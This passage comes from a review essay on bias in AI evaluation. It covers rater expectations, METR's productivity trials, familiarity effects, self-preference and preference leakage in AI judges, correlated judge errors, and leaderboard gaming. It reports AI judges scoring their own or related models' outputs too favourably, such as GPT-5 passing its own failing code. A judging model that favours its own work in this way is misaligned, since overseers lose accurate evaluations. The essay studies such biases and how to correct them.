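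Before starting, people who expected a better model than they would get rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, while those who expected a worse one rated it at 4.79. After the three tasks, the first group lowered its ratings and the second raised them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The quality of the finished work depended on the model's real capability, and the description had no detectable effect on it. The quality of people's work also did not predict how they revised their opinion of the model. Those revisions were associated with whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it.

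The remaining gap is more striking because the people with inflated expectations were using weaker models on average, since nobody can oversell the best model in a family or undersell the worst, and they still thought more highly of them. However, the paper reports a significance test only for the gap before use, not for the gap at the end. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated only weakly with those of human raters (about 0.30, similar to the correlation between human raters), so a small effect of expectations on quality could have gone unnoticed.

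Frequent chatbot users did not appear more resistant to the description than occasional users, though the study may have been too small to detect a difference. The question was about chatbot use in general, so the results don't show whether long experience with the particular model would have made users more resistant.

The description also changed how people worked. On the acronym task, those with inflated expectations sent more, shorter messages in quick succession, while those with low expectations wrote longer messages and collaborated more. These differences had no clear effect on the acronyms, but they could matter in a safety evaluation, where the result often depends on how patiently the evaluator tries to draw out a hidden ability.

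Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, found a similar pattern with a fictional brand. British participants chose between a model with five stars for performance and one with three, without knowing that both were GPT-4o mini. Among the 173 people who also saw an energy label, 68 chose the greener three-star model. Their median satisfaction was 5.33, against 6.00 for those who chose the five-star model. Because participants chose their own model, this is weaker evidence than a study that assigns descriptions at random.

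An outside evaluator who reads a launch announcement before testing the model is in much the same position as these participants. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity or measuring expectations alongside the ratings. A developer could give evaluators access under a code name, which would be easy for a short test of answers but much harder for an embedded evaluator who talks to the people training the model.

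### When there is no AI at all

Placebo experiments go further by using no AI at all. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told people that an adaptive AI was supporting them as they solved word puzzles, although no such system existed. People who believed they had this support expected to do better, and still had a higher opinion of their performance after finishing.

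Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, looked for an effect on performance itself. A letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and participants had to pick which of two letters it had been. They wore electrodes on their fingers and were told that an AI would read their stress levels and adjust the task. The screen showed the AI as active in one half of the session and inactive in the other, but there was no AI in either half. Some participants had read that the system improved performance, and others that it was unreliable and had made earlier users perform worse.

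The 64 people in the final sample expected to do better with the AI, even if they had read the negative description. The 58 whose responses the researchers could analyse did do slightly better. Their reactions averaged 604 milliseconds when the supposed AI was active and 611 when it was not, and their accuracy was 90.1% against 89.4%. For comparison, practice alone cut reaction times by 23 milliseconds between the first half and the second.

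In an online follow-up, 90 people read the negative description, and some had to pass a comprehension test before going on. They no longer expected to give more correct answers with the AI, but they still expected to be faster and to do better overall. Warning people that a system may not work therefore does not reliably make their expectations neutral.

Safety evaluators face this problem in uplift studies, which test whether access to a model helps novices with tasks such as dangerous biology. Participants know whether they have the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) lists this among its limitations and says that no placebo exists for access to a language model. The effect Kloft and colleagues found, a gain of less than one percentage point on a simple task, could not account for a large difference in the number of questions answered correctly, although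 confidence might matter more in a long and discouraging task. Expectations are much more likely to distort participants' own accounts of how much a model helped them.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by METR, provides the clearest comparison between how much an AI tool seemed to help and how much it did help. The trial involved 16 developers who had contributed to large, mature open-source projects for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour.

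Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it disallowed. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded the time they spent on each task, and most also recorded their screens.

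The effect of AI is

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative number means that AI saved time. The last column below applies each estimate to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Change in time | A 100-minute task takes |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
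| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' impression afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers expected AI to save about a quarter of their time. Afterward, they believed it had saved a fifth, but their work had actually taken a fifth longer. Using AI moved their estimate by 4 percentage points, leaving most of the original 43-point error.

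The 95% confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39% more time. Even at the lower end, the developers' impression was 22 points too favourable. The raw averages gave a larger slowdown of 34%, which Becker and colleagues adjusted down because the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were slightly harder, judging by the forecasts.

The participants' forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the times those tasks took, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they could not observe how much time AI saved on any one task, because nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so they had to imagine how long it would have taken otherwise. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. Some said that the work took less effort, and easier work may seem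 quicker.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' over-optimism about AI, their deep knowledge of the projects and the projects' size. Lack of practice with Cursor does not seem to have been the main reason. Developers who had used it before slowed down by a similar amount, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. With only 16 developers, these subgroup comparisons are suggestive at best.

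In a later note on how it presents its research, METR (2025) called the finding that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" much more robust than the finding that AI slows developers down. The first finding is also the one that matters for evaluators, because the developers misjudged the tools even though they had no apparent reason to flatter Anthropic or Cursor.

### The 2026 follow-up

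METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 others, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. It estimates a 4% cut for the new recruits, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger. More developers now declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The tasks on which AI would have helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing. The lower pay of $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from taking part. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which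 makes the time spent on any one task hard to define.

Some of this selection was already present in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks from the study that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. This would make AI's measured effect look worse than its true effect across all the developer's work. It explains less of the misjudgment, since METR asked developers how AI had affected the tasks in the study.

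*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside re-analysis, tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. Using deliberately high assumptions, it estimates a speedup of about 20%. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models appear to speed developers up materially. The 2025 slowdown therefore no longer describes what AI tools can do.

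METR's account of the second experiment gives no new average for how much faster developers felt, so nobody can calculate the gap between impression and measurement as in 2025. If tools now save a fifth of the time and users think so too, their impressions have become accurate because the tools improved, without users becoming better judges.

The follow-up also exposes a problem for studies of familiarity. People who depend on a tool refuse to be in the group that goes without it, so the experiment loses the most attached users, whose judgment a researcher would most like to test.

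METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. METR expects questions about value to be more informative than the questions about speed in earlier staff surveys. People who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains.

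That pattern has at least three possible explanations. Practice may make people better at using AI, people who benefit more may use it more, or heavy users may have come to overrate it. The survey cannot distinguish between them. METR checked the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could inspect public work by only two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

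METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suggests that the employees knew about its earlier trial and adjusted their answers towards the truth, that they might have overreacted to the trial, or that AI might suit their work less well. It leans weakly towards the first explanation, which is also the most flattering to METR.

### Liking what is familiar

Repeated exposure alone can make people like something more. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) showed people nonsense words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of strangers, some only once or twice and others up to 25 times. People rated the items they had seen more often more favourably. Bornstein's (1989) meta-analysis of more than 200 experiments found an average correlation of about 0.26 between exposure and liking.

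Montoya and colleagues (2017) combined results from 81 articles on mere exposure and found that liking rises with repetition at first, then levels off and falls. If liking for AI models followed the same curve, a rater might be more biased in the second week of use than after a year. But unlike a photograph, a model produces something new each time, which may postpone boredom, and its users learn whether its answers are good. It is reasonable to grow to like a model that has been right many times, and the mere exposure effect is only the part of that liking that the model's performance does not justify.

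Attachment to a familiar model was clearly visible in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o. Many users protested, and some described the change as losing a companion. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

The protest is good evidence that people were attached to GPT-4o but poor evidence that the attachment distorted their judgment. Some people may have preferred GPT-4o's warmer style from the first day, and those who complained were not a random sample of users. Someone built a website where visitors chose between unlabelled answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. VentureBeat reported that month that a slight majority of the results people had posted favoured GPT-5, while a substantial share still favoured GPT-4o, so the name apparently did not fully explain the second group's preference. However, visitors chose whether to take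 the test and whether to post their results, and a blind preference for GPT-4o could itself come from having grown used to its style.

### What experienced users notice

One drawback of replacing experienced raters with newcomers is that newcomers are less likely to have seen a model's rare faults. Suppose a model makes a certain serious error in one conversation out of 50. Someone who has had 10 conversations with it has an 18% chance of having seen the error (1 − 0.98¹⁰). After 200 conversations, the chance is 98%. An experienced user may also know which kinds of question tend to produce the error and can test for it in a new version.

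There is little direct evidence that experience with a model makes people better judges of it. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) offers some support. Participants with access to a language model thought they had learned more than those without it, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, even after the researchers controlled for actual learning. People who had used such models before the experiment reported about two-thirds of a point less learning than those who had not. But that second figure includes participants who had no AI in the experiment. Prior use was also not randomly assigned, so earlier users may simply have been people who are harder to impress.

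The developers in METR's first trial knew their projects very well, which is different from knowing the model. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They evidently noticed many individual faults, yet they still thought the tool had saved them time. An experienced evaluator's list of specific faults, which other people can check, may therefore deserve more trust than their overall impression.

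### An experiment on prior use

None of the experiments above randomly assigned people a model to use for weeks and then tested how they judged it. Morabito and colleagues studied a single session and left the effect of repeated exposure to longer studies. A suitable experiment would need two models of similar ability, here called A and B, and raters who had used neither.

1. Chance assigns each rater to use A, B or neither for a month, with a minimum amount of use each week. Varying that minimum would show whether any liking eventually declines.
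2. Everyone then compares new answers from A and B, half of them unlabelled and half with the true names.
3. The researchers plant errors in some answers from each model and ask raters to mark any errors they find.

The effect of exposure on preference is the share of comparisons that system A wins among its own users, minus the share it wins among system B's users. In an invented example, A wins 56% of unlabelled comparisons among its own users and 48% among B's, a difference of 8 points. When the names are shown, the shares are 63% and 45%, a difference of 18 points. Familiarity with the style would account for 8 of those points, and seeing the name would add 10.

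An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8 points would require about 610 independent judgments in each group. Judgments by the same person tend to be similar, so 600 judgments from 30 people would not be enough, but 100 people in each group judging 20 unlabelled pairs each probably would be.

The planted errors would show whether the experienced raters were biased or better informed. If A's users found more of the errors in A's answers than newcomers did, without raising more false alarms, their experience would have made them better evaluators. If each group of users found fewer errors in the answers of the model they knew than in the other model's, familiarity would be causing them to miss faults. Experience could help raters find some kinds of error and cause them to miss others. The same design would work with transcripts of AI agents instead of answers. Recruitment would be the hardest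 part, since people who have never used a leading model are becoming scarce and may differ from everyone else. Researchers could avoid this problem by testing two unreleased models, if a developer would provide them.

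## AI models as judges of AI models

People who have never used a leading model are hard to recruit, but AI judges are easy to experiment on. Researchers can show a judge the same two answers thousands of times, replace one, and calculate how predictable each text is to the judge. Much of the evidence comes from older models, and the strongest judges in these experiments date from 2025.

### How an AI judge scores an answer

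In a pairwise comparison, an AI judge chooses between answers labelled A and B. Like any language model, the judge assigns a probability to each possible next word before it writes one. Researchers take the probabilities of "A" and "B" and rescale them to add up to one. If "A" has a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, answer A scores 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75.

The order of the answers can affect a model's verdict more than their content does. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), GPT-4 reversed its verdict 25% of the time when the answers were swapped, GPT-3.5 58% of the time and Llama 2 89% of the time. A judge that chose at random would reverse half its verdicts, so a rate well above 50% means that the judge is favoring a position. Researchers usually correct for this by asking once in each order and averaging each answer's two scores.

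Judges can also score one answer at a time, either on a scale such as one to five or against a rubric, a list of criteria that the answer meets or fails.

### Findings from 2024

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to score its own outputs above equally good ones from other sources. The term describes a pattern in the scores and doesn't imply that the model has any idea of itself.

Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then compare their own summaries with those written by people and by the other models. All three tended to favour their own. They could also recognise their own summaries more often than chance, with GPT-4 right 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries, their preference for those summaries rose or fell accordingly. In another test, the researchers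 told the models who had written each summary, sometimes falsely. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched their preference to the summary labelled with their own name.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they had no independent measure of which summary was better. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human votes as that measure. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its answer to a rival's, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the rival's. The study's measure of bias is the difference between these rates, 52 percentage points.

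That figure is probably too high. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. If some human votes are mistakes, mistakes will make up a larger share of the few votes against GPT-4, so even an unbiased judge would disagree with those votes more often.

### Are the judge's own answers better?

A strong model's answers are often better than the ones they are compared with. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Surface* that the gap between the scores a judge gives itself and those it gives other models therefore reflects both bias and quality. Researchers have since found several ways to separate the two.

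One approach is to keep the answers the same and change the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used judges from four model families to compare answers from all four, collecting 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own answers, so the study measures preference for other models in the judge's family. In the table, support is the share of comparisons that a family's answers won, with a tie counting as half a win.

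| Answers from | Support from same-family judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in points (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The average difference was 6.7 points, and the two judges favoured models from their own families equally. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families would make Qwen appear to have a bias of 16 points and Yi none, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. *MLLM‑as‑a‑Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* also found self-preference, and mutual preference within some families, among models that judge image captions.

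Another method replaces the judge's own answer with one of equal quality from a third model. Suppose a judge's own answer is worse than a rival's in 100 comparisons, but the judge still votes for it in 40 of them. If the judge votes for the replacement in 36, self-preference accounts for only 4 of the 40 votes. The other 36 are ordinary errors on questions that are hard for the judge, often made because it got the question wrong itself.

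Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, applied this control to 37,448 comparisons from earlier studies. Only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained, and about half of the experiments no longer showed a significant effect. On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for inferior ones from other models. GPT-5 determined which summaries were inferior in that retest, so its preferences may have influenced the result.

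The control did not remove the effect in every case. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the remaining effect grew with the size of the judge in the Qwen 2.5 family, from 2.8 points for the smallest version tested to 19.3 for the largest, although the figure for the largest is based on only 50 questions.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found larger effects in some newer models. In one experiment, the judges read computer code and predicted whether it would pass a series of tests. Running the tests gave the true answers. For each judge, the researchers calculated

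self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that it wrongly passed ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passed.

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1, most of them about 2 or less, but OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 6 and GPT-5 had 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio partly reflects how rarely it wrongly passed code it hadn't written.

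A strong model's mistakes may also be harder for any judge to catch. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how accurately all 12 judges had marked it. GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and to zero in the easiest. Difficulty therefore explains some but not all of the effect.

The same study also used HealthBench, a test of medical advice, with reference verdicts from a panel of five models. After allowing for its general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than the panel did. When the panel judged that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed a criterion, GPT-5 was about one and a half times as likely to pass its own answer as Claude's. The Llama judges showed no self-preference on this test.

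The two sets of results are compatible. Much of what early studies counted as self-preference was poor judgment, but some strong models do favour their own output. Whether the difference matters depends on how the scores are used. Errors that raise every model's score equally don't change a ranking, but they can lift an unsafe model above a fixed pass mark.

### Recognition or familiarity

A judge might favour its own answers because it can recognise them, or because it scores predictable text more highly and its own text is very predictable to it. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model:

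perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token),

where a token is a word or part of a word. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

Wataoka and colleagues compared AI judges with human voters on answers of differing perplexity. Most judges favoured the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer more strongly than people did. For most of the models tested, this preference was about equally strong whether or not the judge had written the answer. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference may really be a preference for familiar text. They could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because they could not calculate its perplexity.

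An AI judge's preference for predictable text is the closest measured counterpart, though a loose one, to a human rater's preference for a familiar style. A person gets used to a model's style by reading its answers, whereas a text can be predictable to an AI judge that has never encountered it. Predictable text may also be clearer, which would make some of the preference reasonable.

Later results are mixed. Awuni and colleagues found that text from a judge's own model family was more predictable to the judge, with a perplexity of about 2, against about 4 for other text. Controlling for predictability shrank the statistical effect of family by 61%. They warn against concluding that predictability causes 61% of the bias, since something else could make a text both predictable and highly rated. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which studied judges comparing answers in different languages, found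 correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, so perplexity would account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences.

Pombal and colleagues found more support for recognition. In the coding test, self-preference persisted among the most predictable outputs, with a ratio of 1.48. They also asked the nine open-weight judges whether each piece of code was their own. The ratio was 1.88 for code the judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for code they didn't. Predictability may explain more of the preference for related models, which Awuni and colleagues studied, while recognition may explain more of the preference for a model's own work. To settle the question, researchers would have to change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

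### When the judge has taught the model

Developers often train a smaller "student" model on answers written by a larger one. If the larger model then judges the student, it may reward a style the student learned from it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained one copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. They then asked both larger models to compare the two students.

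Their score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers. For example, a student that wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher judges averages 50%, so its score is (60 − 50) ÷ 50 = 20%. The researchers averaged the two students' scores, then repeated the experiment with judges less closely related to the model that wrote the training data.

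| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The judge had trained the writer | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the two teachers, the score was close to zero. This may be because the two models had similar preferences, since the score cannot detect a bias that both judges share.

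Recognition does not seem to explain preference leakage. The judges did no better than chance when asked to identify their students' answers. But a simple classifier trained to tell three students' answers apart was right 82% of the time, so the teachers had left traces in the text. Leakage also grew with the share of training data that came from the teacher, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

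Independence is harder to check for AI judges than for people. A contract or career history can reveal a human evaluator's ties, but most developers do not disclose their training data, so an outsider choosing an AI judge may not know which models were trained on its outputs.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models can be alike even if neither learned from the other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity by how often models agree on multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

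CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. Expected agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1), where k is the number of options per question and a and b are the models' accuracies, measured as the average probability each model gives to the right option.

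If two models are each 80% accurate on questions with four options, their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If they agree on 75% of the questions, their CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A CAPA of 0 means that they agree no more often than their accuracy implies, and the maximum is 1.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from a range of models as right or wrong, without showing them the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. After the researchers controlled for the models' real accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions,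 getting 51% right compared with 41% for the small Qwen model.

A judge with the same misconception as the model it is grading will accept the wrong answer, much as human evaluators who share a developer's assumptions may overlook the same dangers as the developer. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable. Choosing a judge from a rival company may therefore offer less protection than it seems to when evaluating the most capable models.

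### What ten judges are worth

If the judges on a panel make different mistakes, averaging their scores cancels many of them. Suppose that each of n judges makes random errors with variance s², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of their average score is

s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. Ten independent judges, with r = 0, would bring the variance down to 0.10 s². If r = 0.5, it falls only to s²(0.5 + 0.05) = 0.55 s². Since 1 ÷ 0.55 is about 1.8, these ten judges are worth about 1.8 independent ones. The general formula for this effective number is

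n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r),

which can never exceed 1/r. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than two independent ones. As with human evaluators, adding judges does not remove a bias that they all share.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate among nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges decided how pairs of sentences were logically related, and the majority answer from 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel's majority verdict was correct in 72.0% of cases, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points, though identifying the best judge requires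 some correct answers to check against. Kohli estimates that panels of people provide about twice as many independent votes as the model panel.

*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for a panel that checked AI-written labels for online shopping data. It estimates that the panel's 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth 2.6 independent votes. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel can be useful even when it provides less evidence than its size suggests.

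### Testing the remedies

Panels of judges from different model families reduce self-preference more than they reduce shared mistakes. If one judge in five gives models from its own family an extra 6.7 points and the others are neutral, the panel's average rises by only 1.3 points. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five families cut the bias towards GPT-5's code from a ratio of 20 to about 4. But in a study by Awuni and colleagues, panels with one judge related to a competing model still reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

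Choosing judges from different model families doesn't guarantee that they will make different errors, either. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation between judges was nearly as high across families as within them, and the two most similar judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE* found a wider gap, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. A panel's organisers can measure these correlations by testing the judges on a few hundred questions with known answers.

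Hiding the author's name is sensible, since false names changed some verdicts in 2024, but it isn't enough, because most of the effects described here appeared even when the judge wasn't told who had written what. Rewriting the answers can remove some of the remaining clues. When Li and colleagues had another model strip out stylistic features, preference leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test against human verdicts, paraphrasing did not help. Roytburg and colleagues retested an earlier study of rewriting and found that two of its three judges had no self-preference to remove once they compared equally bad answers.

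Asking the judge to reason before giving a verdict has had inconsistent results. It made little difference to bias in some experiments, and in Kohli's panel it raised the correlation between judges from 0.39 to 0.46.

Reference answers and precise criteria leave less to the judge's taste. Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference with rubrics than with pairwise comparisons. Self-preference was also small for most judges when the criteria were simple, such as a ban on commas. The coding results show that a judge can still be biased on a criterion with an objective answer if it has to work out that answer itself. A program should replace the judge wherever it can run the test. A written reference answer could help with other questions, but if a related model wrote it, the evaluation would again favor that model family's style.

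Human spot checks can show how biased a judge is. Li and colleagues used human verdicts to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred its student models' answers than wrongly rejected them. Of the five remedies they tried, adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples worked best and cut this difference from 17.8 points to 7.3.

People are not a perfect standard either. The two human raters in Awuni and colleagues' study agreed on only 66.5% of the comparisons. Spot checks also have to be fairly large to reveal a bias of a few percentage points. If a judge is wrong 10% of the time, checking 100 of its verdicts would only narrow its error rate to between about 4% and 16%.

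Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that, when an AI judge is no more capable than the model it is judging, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that would need 1,000 expert labels without an AI judge would still need at least 500 with one. This limit applies particularly to the newest frontier models, because a more capable judge may not exist.

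## Leaderboards and benchmarks with ties to developers

Public leaderboards and benchmarks show how evaluators' ties to developers affect evaluation when a company's reputation depends on the score. Developers supply the models being ranked and sometimes fund the ranking. This evidence is less controlled than experimental evidence, but it comes from evaluations that people rely on.

### How blind votes become a ranking

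Arena, also called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Because the models' names stay hidden until after the vote, the label effects found in experiments with human raters should be small.

A ranking by win rate alone would flatter any model that had met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method common in sports rankings. It gives each AI model a strength, π, and assumes that

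probability that A beats B = π_A ÷ (π_A + π_B).

A model with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 in 75% of votes. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, then converts them to a points scale. On that scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%. The program can also compare two models that have never met, through shared opponents.

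The method assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance. Hiding the names stops them from influencing individual votes, but it can't prevent a developer from choosing which of its models to rank after seeing the results, or from practising on far more of the voters' questions than its rivals have.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found evidence of both problems. They analysed about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this conflict of interest. The project started when they noticed that voters were seeing one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals.

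The main finding of "The Leaderboard Illusion" is that developers could enter unreleased models in Chatbot Arena under code names, see how each one scored and publish only the score they preferred. The researchers asked the anonymous models who had made them and traced 27 variants to Meta in the period before its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their maker. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

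According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer with 27 variants then publicly released one model, which ranked second. Meta later admitted promoting scores from a different version of a model than the one it gave developers, BusinessGhana reported in April 2025. Voters may have judged the promoted version fairly, but customers could not get it.

Access to data was also uneven. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data from the leaderboard and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (those anyone can download) shared 29.7%. Popular entries also appeared more often. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of votes, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Developers that enter more variants also receive more of the visitors' questions, which are useful because some recur. Of the questions from December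 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

To test how much such data help, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% Arena data and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell slightly. The training seems to have taught the model what Arena's visitors ask and like, without making it more knowledgeable.

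Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had stopped or nearly stopped showing voters 205 of the 243 models, although its public list of retired models had only 47 names. Retiring models can distort the ranking of those that remain. If visitors start asking more questions in Russian, for example, a model retired before the change keeps a score based on the old mix of questions, and the program still uses that model's old results to rank the others.

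### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a developer enters several identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200. Each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the developer publishes the highest score.

| Copies tested | Average published score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 |
| 10 | 1,215 |
| 27 | 1,220 |
| 50 | 1,222 |

A rival that entered one model with a true score of 1,210 would on average finish 10 points behind the developer with 27 copies, even though the rival's model is 10 points better and every vote is honest. Most of the gain comes from the first few copies, so a limit of 10 copies would remove little of it.

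Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the real leaderboard. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, so a difference of 17 or more would arise by chance roughly a quarter of the time. A developer who can discard the lower score still benefits from this noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Chance would rarely produce a gap that wide, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

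Those two experiments involve different kinds of gain. Choosing the better of two different models may give customers a better product, but choosing the luckier of two identical models benefits no one. The team's simulation of private testing mixes both kinds of gain. The team also reports the results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box but about 50 points from 20 in the main text.

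### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers chose, and that this width determined the size of the gain. In the operators' own simulation, which used real Arena data and identical models, luck added about 11 points with 50 variants and 3,000 votes. The operators expect this gain to disappear as new votes arrive after release.

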